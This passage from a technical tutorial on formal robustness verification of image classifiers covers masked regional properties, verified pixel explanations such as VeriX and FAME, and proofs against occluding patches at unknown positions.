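At ε = 0.15, the object property holds with a margin of 0.15 and the background property holds with a margin of 0.075. The network is still not robust on the whole image at this ε, because the image (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65) changes each pixel by exactly 0.15 and has a margin of −0.375.

Each regional proof assumes that the other region keeps its original values. The worst change to the object reduces the original margin of 0.6 by 0.45, and the worst change to the background reduces it by 0.525. Each reduction is smaller than the margin, but together they total 0.975, which exceeds it.

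For a linear classifier, one can repair the argument by adding the costs and comparing the total with the margin. This doesn't work for a network with ReLUs. Suppose that a network's margin is

$$0.1 - \max(0,\; s + t - 0.15),$$

where $s$ is the increase in the object's brightness, $t$ is the increase in the background's brightness, and both lie between 0 and 0.15. Changing either alone has no effect at all, so both regional proofs leave the full margin of 0.1. Changing both by 0.15 brings the margin to −0.05. Even two comfortable regional results can therefore hide a failure in combination.

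De Palma and colleagues give the example of a small classifier trained on breast cancer data. It has nine input features, each of which may change by 0.6. Their verifier proved that the classifier's answer stays the same when features 1 to 5 and feature 8 change together. When feature 7 could change as well, the verifier found a counterexample.

A proof for one set of free pixels also covers every subset of it, as Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*. Similarly, a counterexample for a small region is also a counterexample for any larger region that contains it. If the object and the background can both change in service, the engineer should verify them together. If verification fails with the full ε at every pixel, it may still succeed with a graded mask. In the four-pixel example, the property holds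 at ε = 0.15 if the background can change at most a quarter as much as the object.

### Where masks come from

Hand annotation gives the most control, because a person can include the whole sign and leave out the pole. It is laborious, because a local robustness property concerns one image and each image needs its own mask. It is still practical for checking a few hundred images, and public segmentation datasets already include such masks.

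Bounding boxes take less work to draw than segmentation masks, and many object-detection datasets include them. But a round sign fills only 79% of the square around it, and a triangular sign fills half of its box, so the rest of the pixels allowed to change are background. These extra pixels make the property harder to prove, though a proof for the box also covers changes confined to the sign. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) found classifiers more robust under attack with segmentation masks than with boxes or full images. Removing the part of the attack that fell on the background also made them substantially more robust. For a fixed network, restricting the allowed changes can never reduce robustness, because a smaller set contains no new counterexamples. However, the experiment measured resistance to only one attack, so it proved nothing about the allowed images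 that the attack did not try.

Segmentation models can draw masks automatically. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses such masks to exclude the background from a measure of image corruption. It warns that the quality of the measure depends on the mask generator, and notes that masks can also be applied to ordinary pixel-based sets. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) used segmentation and, as an alternative, a model that predicts where people look in a picture. This model scores each pixel, and pixels that score above the midpoint between the image's lowest and highest scores count as foreground. The alternative works for objects outside a segmentation model's list of classes, but dirt need not collect where people look.

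Engineers can calculate the mask if they know the geometry of the camera and the scene. The pixel bounds in the MetaRoom benchmark, for example, come from projecting a dense cloud of 3D points from a room into the image. These bounds act like a graded mask, because a pixel on an evenly coloured wall gets a narrow interval and one on the edge of an object gets a wide one. A pixel's original value may not be at the centre of its interval, so the simplest approach is to write both bounds directly into the query.

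Some segmentation benchmarks choose pixels by brightness. Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, select pixels above 150 on the scale from 0 to 255 and darken them by one level. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* selects pixels at random from those above 150 in every colour channel. The brightness rule takes almost no computation and needs no model, and on MNIST, where white digits appear on black, it picks out the strokes. On other images it can select the background instead. The worked example in Pal and colleagues' paper is a 4 × 4 image of a dark "1" on a bright ground, and the thirteen pixels that exceed 150 are all in the background.

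The competition's VGG-16 benchmark chooses the free pixels at random. This is a reasonable way to test how many free pixels a verifier can handle, but the resulting set doesn't correspond to any physical process. A mask can also be derived from the network by finding which pixels do not affect its answer, as the next section describes. All of these methods assume that the region's position is fixed. A sticker that could be anywhere in the image requires many masks at once, which a later section covers.

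### Why fewer free pixels make proofs easier

A mask leaves fewer possible counterexamples and also simplifies the verifier's computation. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer adds the four pixels of the example and subtracts 1.6, which gives 0.4 on the original image. If every pixel can change by up to ε = 0.15, the neuron's range is [−0.2, 1.0]. This range straddles zero, so the verifier has to approximate the ReLU or split the problem there. If only the object's pixels can change, the range is [0.1, 0.7]. The ReLU then passes its input through unchanged, so the verifier needs neither step.

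The same saving appears in the last step of linear bound propagation, which produces a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change at most a given number of pixels, and uses the fact that each changed pixel lowers such a function by its own worst-case contribution. With a mask, the verifier adds up these contributions over only the free pixels. If only a handful of pixels are free, it can also split their ranges into pieces, which would be infeasible with 784 free pixels.

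Experiments support this. When Stuart and Duggirala enlarged the patch in their kidney scans, the running time rose from under an hour to more than a week. Shapira and colleagues build on an earlier tool, Calzone, which lets chosen pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps the rest fixed. Before it plans a proof, Calzone tries 400 random sets of each size up to 99 pixels to measure how often its basic verifier succeeds and how long it takes. Shapira and colleagues consider verification unlikely to succeed when 121 pixels of a 364-pixel image are free to change.

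Sampling methods gain much less from a mask. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* reports that the exact part of an earlier method ran out of time and memory as the number of changed pixels grew. The paper's own method runs the network on thousands of sampled images, so its running time depends mainly on the speed of the network. Lung X-rays of 512 × 512 pixels took 5.6 minutes on average. The method gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a certificate. With 99.7% confidence, the computed ranges contain the network's outputs for at least 99.9% of images drawn from the perturbation set.

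In deep convolutional networks, a mask helps less with each layer. Convolutions often compute each output from a 3 × 3 window of inputs, which spreads a change by one position in each direction. VGG-16 has 13 of these layers and halves the width and height of its grid five times. A 10 × 10 patch at the centre of its 224 × 224 input can affect 12 × 12 positions after the first convolution, or 0.3% of the grid. By the last convolution, the grid is 14 × 14 and the patch can affect 12 × 12 of its positions, or 73%.

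Most neurons in the late layers therefore have ranges instead of fixed values, and the bounds they receive have already loosened in earlier layers. The mask still saves a great deal of computation in the early layers, where most of VGG-16's neurons are. In a fully connected network, every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel, so the perturbation reaches all of them immediately and the mask only narrows their ranges.

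Pal and colleagues use "robustness sensitivity" to measure how far the effect of attacked pixels spreads in segmentation networks. It is the number of output pixels whose label changes or remains undetermined, divided by the number of attacked input pixels. For three MNIST networks and 100 digit images, with one to five pixels attacked, the average stayed between about 0.01 and 0.03. However, each attacked pixel changed by only one grey level in 255, so larger changes could spread much further.

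### Mistakes in the mask

The best way to catch a wrong mask is to read the bounds back from the finished query file, mark every pixel whose lower and upper bounds differ, and overlay the marked pixels on the image the network receives. It also helps to check that the original image satisfies all the bounds and that the network gives it the expected label.

The most common problem to check for is misalignment. If a program crops or resizes the image but not the mask, the free region ends up beside the object, and any counterexample will have its changes there too. If the verifier finds a proof instead, the mistake is visible only in the overlay. Resizing can also give a binary mask fractional values. When the program averages blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, a block with 10 object pixels gets the value 0.2, and the edge of the object may then change by only a fifth of ε. Rounding every positive entry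 up to 1 prevents this.

The order of the pixels also matters. Pal and colleagues list the pixels column by column, while many programs go row by row. Their 4 × 4 example frees variables 4 and 13, counting from zero. Column by column, these are the second pixel of the first row and the fourth pixel of the second row. A program that reads the list row by row would instead free the first pixel of the second row and the second pixel of the fourth. This flips the mask along its diagonal, an error that is obvious on a picture of a car but easy to miss on a round sign.

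Normalisation causes a different kind of error. For many networks, each pixel must have a mean subtracted and then be divided by a standard deviation $\sigma$, so ε has to be divided by $\sigma$ too. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, a change of 0.15 in the image becomes 0.6 at the network's input. An engineer who writes 0.15 there permits a change of only 0.0375 in the image. In the four-pixel example, the whole image would then pass with a margin of 0.356, although it fails at the intended ε. The typical sign of this error is that proofs succeed surprisingly easily. If the frozen pixels keep their raw values while the free ones are normalised, the set of allowed inputs does not contain the original image, and the check on the original image fails at once.

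A region cut too tightly around the object is harder to notice because it makes the result look better. Suppose the object's rim falls on pixel 4. With pixels 1, 2 and 4 free, the weights add up to 6 and the certified radius is 0.1, half the 0.2 that the tight mask gives. Widening the mask by a pixel or two and rerunning the check exposes the problem. If the radius drops sharply, the result depends on exactly where the annotator drew the outline. A proof for the wider region also covers the narrower one, so it is safer to draw the free region generously. When the background is the free region, a tight outline has the opposite effect and lets the object's rim vary. The changes in the counterexamples then cluster along the outline.

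Finally, the segmentation model may be wrong. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) tested Meta's general-purpose segmentation model on corrupted images and measured the overlap between predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. For the foreground, the overlap was 0.57 on clean images, 0.44 under the strongest Gaussian noise and 0.26 under the strongest defocus blur. For the background, it was still 0.99 under that blur, so a score averaged over all pixels would hide the failure. Two attacks also produced masks larger than the original, and another produced smaller ones. Newer models may do better, but engineers often want guarantees for blurred and noisy images. A mask that changes size abruptly between neighbouring video frames is a warning sign. Engineers can measure the error by comparing a sample of the masks with hand-drawn ones, counting the overlap on the object alone.

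## Finding features that do not affect the output

A verifier can also find a mask instead of being given one. It tests which pixels can change by up to ε without changing the network's answer, and the pixels that fail the test form a verified explanation of that answer. Researchers developed the idea for settings such as lending and medicine, where a plausible guess at the reasons for a decision isn't enough. For a regional check, the pixels that pass are at least as interesting, because they form a region where changes of up to ε are already proven not to affect the answer.

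### What a verified explanation guarantees

Divide the pixels of an image $x$ into two sets, $A$ and $B$. Then $A$ is a verified explanation at ε if

$$\text{for all } x': \quad x'_A = x_A \;\text{ and }\; \|x'_B - x_B\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives a slightly more general form of this definition that also covers networks with a numerical output. For a classifier, it is a regional property whose mask is 1 on $B$ and 0 on $A$. The search chooses this mask rather than starting with a fixed one, and it tries to make $B$ as large as possible.

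The whole image is always a verified explanation because it leaves nothing to change, so an explanation is informative only if it is small. Wu, Wu and Barrett call an explanation optimal if no pixel can move from $A$ to $B$, meaning that for every pixel in $A$, some permitted change to that pixel and $B$ together changes the answer.

An optimal explanation need not be the smallest one. *Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that one input can have several distinct minimal explanations. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) illustrate a case with three features in which fixing features 2 and 3 together is enough and fixing either one alone is not, but fixing feature 1 alone is also enough. The number of candidates to search for the smallest explanation can grow exponentially, so practical methods look for an optimal one instead.

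Whether a pixel is irrelevant also depends on ε, so calling it irrelevant means little unless ε is given. For one handwritten 0, Wu, Wu and Barrett found that every pixel was irrelevant at ε = 0.01, so the network was robust on the whole ε-ball and the explanation was empty. As they raised ε, more pixels had to stay fixed.

### How VeriX builds the two sets

VeriX, the tool in that work, goes through the image one pixel at a time:

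1. Put the pixels in order, starting with those that seem to matter least. Both sets start empty.
2. Take the next pixel and write a query in which this pixel and everything already in $B$ may change by up to ε. All other pixels keep their values.
3. Run the verifier on the query.
4. If the verifier finds a proof, add the pixel to $B$. If not, add it to $A$, and keep the counterexample if there is one.
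5. Continue until no pixels remain.

In the paper's example with nine features, the verifier finds proofs for features 1, 2 and 3 and counterexamples for 4 and 5. The next query frees features 1, 2, 3 and 6 and succeeds. The queries for features 7 and 9 also succeed, but the one for 8 fails, which leaves features 4, 5 and 8 as the explanation.

Each successful query covers all of $B$, so the last successful one proves the final result. This proof requires only a sound verifier, but guaranteeing optimality also requires a complete one. $B$ contained three features when the verifier rejected feature 4, and six at the end. A counterexample for a small region is still a counterexample when the region grows, so a rejected feature can never become acceptable later, and one pass is enough. If the verifier times out, VeriX puts the feature in $A$, which keeps the explanation valid but may make it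 larger than necessary.

Each explanation requires at least one query per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit. With the complete verifier Marabou and ε = 0.03, an explanation took on average 161 seconds for a fully connected MNIST network and 12,935 seconds (about 3.6 hours) for a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs.

On traffic signs, the pixels in $A$ were mostly inside the sign, for example on the arrow of "keep right" or the digits of "50". On MNIST, they were also scattered over the black background. Blank pixels can matter a great deal because they help distinguish one digit from another. For example, a white stroke down the left side of a 2 could turn it into a 0.

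*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) describes pixel explanations as correct but of questionable interpretability, and builds explanations from features inside the network instead. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds them from concepts. Scattered pixels are also hard for an engineer to use, because no splash of mud covers exactly those pixels. An engineer can instead group the pixels into sky, pole and sign face before the search starts. The procedure works with groups of pixels as features, and three groups need only three queries.

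### Why the order matters

Every pixel added to $B$ reduces the remaining margin. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the worst permitted change to pixel 1 reduces it by 0.4, the worst changes to pixels 2 and 3 reduce it by 0.2 each, and these reductions add up. If VeriX starts with pixel 1, it adds that pixel to $B$ and only 0.1 remains, so pixels 2 and 3 both end up in the explanation. If it starts with pixels 2 and 3, it adds both to $B$, and only pixel 1 ends up in the explanation. Both explanations are optimal, although the first is twice as large as the second.

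VeriX estimates how much a pixel matters by setting it to zero, or inverting it, and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. Processing pixels in order of this estimate gave explanations averaging 180.6 pixels on MNIST at ε = 0.05, compared with 294.2 for a random order. On traffic signs at ε = 0.005, the reduction was smaller, from 383.5 to 357.0.

Boumazouza and colleagues object that a good order requires the knowledge that the explanation is supposed to provide. They are right, but a bad order only makes $A$ larger and cannot make the proof wrong, so any guess that is quick to compute will do as a starting point.

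*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that uses a better order for testing pixels. For each pixel, VeriX+ lets that pixel alone vary by up to ε and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It then puts the pixels with the highest bounds first. Unlike zeroing a pixel, this accounts for the change that the later queries will allow. De Palma and colleagues compared the orders on a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLUs, using the same search algorithm and the same ε. VeriX's order left 737 pixels in the explanation, VeriX+'s left 357, and their own, which ranks pixels by a bound on the margin instead of the score, left 352.

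### Fewer queries and larger networks

VeriX+ also saves queries by testing pixels in batches. It tries to free half of the candidates at once. If the verifier finds a proof, VeriX+ adds the whole batch to $B$; otherwise it splits the batch and tries again. With a complete verifier, this gives the same explanation as testing one pixel at a time. Within each query, VeriX+ checks the rival class with the highest score first, because that check is the most likely to fail and a failure ends the query.

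On a small convolutional traffic-sign network at ε = 0.01, the new order and the batches together cut the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels and the time from 1,898 to 251 seconds. Explanations were also smaller for an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, averaging 128 pixels for correctly classified digits, compared with 177 for a normally trained network. These averages exclude images with an empty explanation, whose share rose from 4% to 52.3% with adversarial training.

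All these networks are tiny. The fully connected MNIST network has two hidden layers of ten neurons and classifies 93.76% of digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not scale to large modern models.

On larger networks, timeouts become the main obstacle. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations in the original sense for three MNIST images, using a convolutional network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs, ε = 0.25 and a limit of 60 seconds per query. After about four hours per image, the explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and the verifier had found no counterexamples. The explanations were valid, but there was no evidence that any of the pixels in them mattered.

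Their definition, the verifier-optimal robust explanation, separates these cases. Pixels with a proof are invariants, pixels with a counterexample are counterfactuals, and pixels with no result from the verifier are unknowns. The algorithm, FaVeX, lets the unknowns keep changing in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. For the same three images, the explanation grew slightly, to 457 pixels, but 207 of them now had a counterexample, and the time fell to 74 minutes. FaVeX also starts its attacks from the most damaging image of the previous query and varies only the pixel it has just added. On networks with 20 to 100 ReLUs, it was up to 16 times as fast as the batch search of VeriX+.

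A mask that relies on the proof can let only the invariants vary and must hold the unknowns fixed. The definition also requires that the verifier cannot prove any further feature invariant, but the paper's breast cancer example violates this requirement. Feature 8 is classified as a counterfactual only because feature 7, an unknown, was free to change when the verifier checked feature 8. A second pass over the rejected features, with the unknowns held fixed, would prove feature 8 invariant.

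FAME takes a different route and frees many pixels from a single bound. It can't simply test all the pixels separately and free every one that passes, because regional proofs do not add up. Instead, it runs linear bound propagation once. For each rival class $k$, this gives

$$\text{margin over } k \;\ge\; M_k - \sum_{j \in B} c_{k,j},$$

where $M_k$ is the value of the bound at the original image and $c_{k,j}$ is the most that pixel $j$ can subtract by changing within ε. If the right-hand side stays above zero for every rival class, FAME can free all of $B$ at once. Choosing the largest such $B$ is a knapsack problem, in which each pixel has a cost and each rival class has a budget. FAME solves it approximately, by repeatedly taking the pixel that uses the smallest share of its tightest budget.

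In deep networks the bound is often too loose to free many pixels. FAME therefore computes it for images in which at most a given number of pixels change, frees no more than that number, and repeats the calculation with tighter bounds. This was tested on ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255. On average, one round freed 5.5 of 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory on this network. The paper reports only 241 freed pixels for the complete pipeline, which is odd because the additional steps can only free more. Perhaps the two averages cover different images.

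| Method | Network | ε | Pixels that must stay fixed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Small convolutional, traffic signs | 0.01 | 569 of 1,024 | 1,898 s |
| VeriX+ | Same network | 0.01 | 356 of 1,024 | 251 s |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Same network, other computer | 0.01 | 322 of 1,024 | 138 s |
| FAME, repeated rounds | ResNet-2B, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 548 of 1,024 | 1,935 s |
| FaVeX | About 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | 457 of 784 | 4,447 s |

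On the computer used for FAME, VeriX+ alone took 185 seconds for the traffic-sign network and left 338 pixels in the explanation. FAME does not always give the smaller explanation, although the paper reports consistent gains. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME left 333 pixels in 9 seconds, while VeriX+ left 313 in 56 seconds.

### A guarantee against one chosen class

Mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is much more dangerous than mistaking it for "no passing". *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user choose which wrong class to guard against. Its tool, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score. It then looks for the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can each change by up to ε, with all other pixels fixed, while the original class still scores higher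 than the chosen one. A binary search needs only about ten solver calls for a 784-pixel image.

ViTaX lists the pixels that may change, whereas VeriX lists those that must not. The ViTaX paper nevertheless compares the two lists by size and treats the shorter one as better, reporting 121 pixels for ViTaX on MNIST and 472 for VeriX. A longer list of pixels that may safely change is actually a stronger result. The running times, 12 seconds for ViTaX and 700 for VeriX, are also for different tasks, because ViTaX checks one rival class and VeriX checks all of them. A ViTaX proof for the stop sign therefore does not rule out that the same changes could make the network classify it as "no passing".

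An engineer with a hand-drawn mask may find the idea of a single rival class more useful than the ranking. A regional query with one rival is easier to prove and may succeed where the full query times out.

Wang and colleagues also report results for residual networks with up to about 694,000 parameters, at roughly a minute per image. For these networks they used CP-Star, a solver from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. CP-Star gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so these results are not certificates.

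### Why a saliency map is not a proof

The ranking in ViTaX is a gradient saliency map, a common way to show which pixels matter to a network. The map gives each pixel the slope of a class score with respect to that pixel, and it takes a single backward pass through the network. But a slope describes only very small changes around the original image. Suppose that a pixel has the value 0.5 and the margin is

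$$0.2 - 3\max(0,\; x - 0.6).$$

At a pixel value of 0.5 the slope is zero, so the map shows the pixel as irrelevant. At 0.7 the margin is −0.1 and the answer has changed. A verifier would accept the pixel as irrelevant at ε = 0.1 and reject it at ε = 0.2.

An engineer can still use a saliency map to choose a mask, by freeing every pixel whose slope is below some threshold and running one query. If the verifier finds a proof, the free pixels are a valid $B$, though probably not the largest. If it doesn't, a lower threshold frees fewer pixels and may work. An engineer who instead frees only the salient pixels and freezes the rest is assuming that the frozen pixels cannot affect the output, which a saliency map cannot show.

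Researchers have also tried to certify the map itself. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Wicker and colleagues that certifies that a gradient-based explanation remains stable when the image or the network's parameters change slightly. A similar check for changes such as brightness could require that the map shift by no more than a set amount over the permitted range. This could expose a network whose largest slopes move from the sign to the sky at dusk while the label stays the same. It would not replace a robustness proof, because the label can change even when the map does not. This can happen with a linear classifier, which has the same slopes everywhere.

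### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

A verifier can prove that certain pixels do not affect one network's answer for one image and one value of ε. An engineer who calls the background irrelevant usually means that it *should* not affect the answer, because the correct label does not depend on it. Calculations on the network cannot establish this, because it is a judgment about the world.

The two can point in opposite directions. Take a classifier that separates boats from cars and has learned to look for water. Reduce a photograph of a boat to one pixel of hull, $h$, and one pixel of water, $w$, both with the value 0.5, and let the margin for "boat" be

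$$0.5 + 0.4\,(h - 0.5) + 5\,(w - 0.5).$$

At ε = 0.15, the hull can lower the margin by 0.06 and the water can lower it by 0.75. VeriX puts the hull in $B$ and the water in $A$, whichever comes first. This is a correct explanation of a bad classifier. Each meaning of "irrelevant" now leads to a different mask:

| Frozen as irrelevant | Free to change | Smallest margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
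| Hull, because the network hardly uses it | Water | −0.25 | Counterexample |
| Water, because it should not matter | Hull | 0.44 | Proof |

The mask drawn from the explanation lets the water change, which immediately reveals the fault. The hand-drawn mask looks more sensible but hides the fault. The proof succeeds because the network largely ignores the boat.

The hull is irrelevant at ε = 0.15, which is reasonable because a slightly darker boat is still a boat. At a much larger ε, where the hull can take any value from 0 to 1, the margin is still at least 0.3. This is worrying because the network classifies the image as "boat" whatever replaces the hull. It helps to compute the explanation at both a small and a large ε. The object should be irrelevant at the small ε and relevant at the large one.

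An explanation can reasonably include background pixels, such as the black pixels around a handwritten 2. When the image is a photograph, background pixels in the explanation should be examined more closely, and training the network to ignore them may fix the problem.

The VeriX paper gives a traffic-sign example similar to the boat. Anchors, a heuristic explainer, picked out the parts of a "keep right" sign that were supposed to determine the network's classification. When those parts were kept and the background was replaced, the network classified the image as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The replaced area may have included part of the sign, so this does not prove that the scenery determined the result. VeriX would not necessarily have prevented the mistake either, because replacing the background is a far larger change than its traffic-sign explanations allowed in the size comparison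 with Anchors, which was 0.005, or little more than one grey level.

### Leaving irrelevant pixels out of a later check

Even if VeriX has proved that $B$ is irrelevant, freezing $B$ and verifying only $A$ can miss cases where the answer changes only if both change. This did no harm in the boat example, because changing the water alone could change the answer. But suppose that the margin is 0.5 and that each of two pixels can lower it by 0.3. VeriX accepts pixel 1 as irrelevant, which leaves 0.2, and rejects pixel 2. An engineer who then freezes pixel 1 and checks pixel 2 gets a proof with a margin of 0.2, but if both pixels change, the margin is −0.1.

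This is a particularly bad case of regional proofs failing to combine. If an optimal explanation contains any pixel, VeriX has already stored a counterexample in which that pixel and $B$ change together, so the network is not robust on the full ε-ball. Freezing $B$ in the next query removes exactly those images from the search.

VeriX's proof that $B$ is irrelevant assumes that $A$ keeps its original values. While $A$ is fixed, one can safely drop $B$ at the ε used in the proof or any smaller one, but the proof already covers that case, so there is nothing left to check. Once $A$ can change, the proof no longer applies and does not justify dropping $B$.

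The direct solution is a single query in which $A$ and $B$ change together, each within its plausible range. The alternative is to prove a stronger kind of irrelevance. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the permitted values of the two sets of pixels:

$$\text{for all } x'_A \in S_A,\; x'_B \in S_B: \quad f(x'_A, x'_B) = f(x'_A, x_B).$$

This means that $B$ does not affect the output for any permitted $A$. If this holds, a proof that freezes $B$ and varies only $A$ also covers changes to both. The property compares two runs of the network on images that agree on $A$, so the verifier has to handle two copies of the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this property because it allows several networks in one query.

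When the label should stay the same throughout, the direct query is simpler and proves just as much. The version with two copies is worth the added complexity when the label may change with $A$. For example, if $S_A$ contains both boats and cars, the property requires that the water make no difference to the network's answer for any of them. This is close to what people mean when they say that the background should not matter.

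A linear bound gives a test that needs less computation. If the verifier computes the bound with all pixels free, it gives a limit on how much each pixel can reduce the margin, and one can subtract the total for $B$ from the margin before checking $A$. In the example with two pixels, this leaves a margin of 0.2, which pixel 2 can reduce by 0.3, so the check correctly fails. The bounds that FAME computes along the way may not be valid here, because they are computed under a limit on how many pixels change at once.

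*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) loosens the explanation itself by replacing fixed values with inequalities. One small example requires $x_1 \ge 3$, $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$ and $x_3 = 1$, so the first two features can vary as long as they satisfy the inequalities. These constraints show how far $A$ can move before the proof for $B$ stops applying. The scaling tests used small MNIST networks, and the running time of the method that produces the inequalities rose more steeply with the number of layers than VeriX's did.

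## Occlusions and patches whose position is unknown

A fixed mask suits a known region, but dirt, tape, a sticker or a few faulty pixels can appear anywhere in the image. Each possible position $p$ in a set $P$ then has its own mask $m^{(p)}$, and the network has to keep its answer for all of them:

$$\text{for all } p \in P \text{ and all } x': \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\, m^{(p)}_i \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

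The permitted images form a union of regional sets, one per mask. Merging the masks into one would give a much larger set, usually one in which every pixel can change. In the four-pixel example, the margin is 0.6, and at ε = 0.15 the worst changes to the four pixels lower it by 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.45. A single faulty pixel therefore leaves a margin of at least 0.15 wherever it is. Two faulty pixels can break the property, because pixels 1 and 4 together lower the margin by 0.75.

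A separate proof for each mask is enough here because only one patch is present at a time. If two patches can be present, each pair of positions needs its own mask.

### Counting the cases

A 5 × 5 patch fits into a 32 × 32 image at 28 × 28 = 784 positions. At one second per query, checking them all takes 13 minutes. There are 178,433,024 ways to choose three arbitrary pixels, and checking them all would take two days even at one millisecond per query.

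For patches, larger windows reduce the number of queries. An 11 × 11 window contains 49 positions of a 5 × 5 patch, so 16 windows cover all 784 positions. But each query frees 121 pixels instead of 25, so it is more likely to fail. If a window fails, the engineer can split it into smaller ones.

What a proof covers also depends on what the patch may contain. If its pixels can keep their original values, a proof for a 5 × 5 patch covers every smaller patch and every patch that hangs over the edge of the image. A proof for a solid black square does not cover smaller squares. But if the colour is fixed and the square sits on the pixel grid, there are only 784 images, and running the network on all of them is a complete proof. A verifier is needed only when the colour can vary or the patch can lie between pixels.

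### Making the position an input

Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, put extra layers in front of the classifier that draw the patch. Let $a$ and $b$ be the row and column of its top-left corner, $h$ and $w$ its height and width, and $\mu$ its colour. The first layers compute whether the patch covers row $i$:

$$r_i = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \max(0,\, a - i) - \max(0,\, i - a - h + 1)\bigr).$$

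The result is 1 for a covered row and 0 for a row the patch does not touch. The same formula with $b$ and $w$ gives $c_j$ for column $j$. The remaining layers combine the two and paint the pixel:

$$s_{ij} = \max(0,\; r_i + c_j - 1), \qquad x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + s_{ij}\,(\mu - x_{ij}).$$

The formula uses only sums and ReLUs, so an ordinary verifier can search over $a$ and $b$. In the paper's example, the image has the rows (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.72), and the patch is one black pixel. At row 1, column 2, the patch turns the 0.6 into 0. At row 1.5, column 2, it half-covers both pixels of the second column and turns them into 0.3 and 0.36. The formula is less accurate when the patch lies between pixels in both directions. At row 1.5, column 1.5, every $s_{ij}$ is zero, so the patch leaves the image unchanged.

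If every pixel of the patch can change separately by up to ε, each gets its own input. The exact encoding then needs the product of the coverage and the change, which the backend verifier, Marabou, does not support. OccRob replaces the product with another ReLU, whose value is exact for fully covered pixels but too small for partly covered ones. For ε up to 0.4, the largest value in the experiments, every image this encoding produces also occurs with the patch exactly on the grid, so the results with varying colours cover only whole-pixel positions.

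A proof can still fail when the verifier handles all positions at once. Suppose that a grey patch with the value 0.25 covers one pixel of the four-pixel example. The margin is at least 0.1 wherever the patch lands, but interval propagation over all four positions lets pixels 1 and 3 both drop to 0.25, which gives a bound of −0.025. If the verifier checks positions 1 and 2 separately from 3 and 4, the bounds are 0.1 and 0.475, and both proofs succeed. OccRob splits the range of positions in this way and first checks the rival classes that the network ranks as most likely.

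On a fully connected MNIST network with 600 ReLUs, Guo and colleagues proved 25 of 30 images robust to a 5 × 5 patch with ε = 0.05, in 123 seconds on average. With ε = 0.4, the count fell to 8 and the average time rose to 340 seconds. About 7% of the queries at ε = 0.4 timed out, yet the results list every image as either robust or not, so some of the 8 may be unresolved. For a traffic-sign network with 343 ReLUs, 12 of 21 images were robust at ε = 0.05. A direct encoding for a general solver took up to about 30 times as long as their method on patches of one fixed colour. Running a separate query for each position would be a more demanding comparison for the experiments with varying colours.

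The CCTSDB benchmark in VNN-COMP applies the same idea to a detector from the YOLO family, trained on Chinese traffic signs. The query fixes the image and leaves only two inputs free, which set the position of a patch. The verifier therefore searches a rectangle of possible positions, which it can split into smaller regions instead of splitting on neurons. Testing a fine grid of positions first is also a quick way to find counterexamples. But two free inputs do not guarantee an easy proof, since moving the patch can still affect most of the image and many neurons.

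### A few pixels anywhere

Faulty pixels need not be neighbours, so windows don't help. A covering design takes their place. It is a collection of larger pixel sets, called blocks, chosen so that every possible combination of faulty pixels lies inside at least one block. Seven pixels contain 21 pairs, for example, but these seven blocks cover all of them:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

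A proof that lets every pixel in a block vary covers every combination of pixels inside it. A block of 50 pixels contains 19,600 triples, so covering every triple in a 32 × 32 image takes at least 9,104 such blocks, compared with 178 million queries if each triple is checked separately. CoVerD, the tool that Shapira and colleagues built on Calzone, chooses among covering designs with different block sizes by estimating how long each would take. If the proof fails for a block, the result is inconclusive, because the verifier let far more pixels vary than can be faulty. CoVerD then splits the block with another covering design and passes the smallest remaining cases to an exact solver.

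Its successor, *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2026), makes larger blocks provable by using the fact that at most $t$ pixels of a block change. When linear bound propagation produces a linear function of the pixels, the method subtracts only the $t$ largest worst-case contributions instead of all of them. For two faulty pixels in the four-pixel example, this gives the exact minimum, 0.6 − 0.45 − 0.3 = −0.15. A simpler bound would subtract twice the largest contribution and give −0.3. That bound corresponds to a set with almost the same volume as the smallest convex set containing the permitted images, yet it was much worse in the experiments. The small extra volume lies in long, sharp corners, and a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner.

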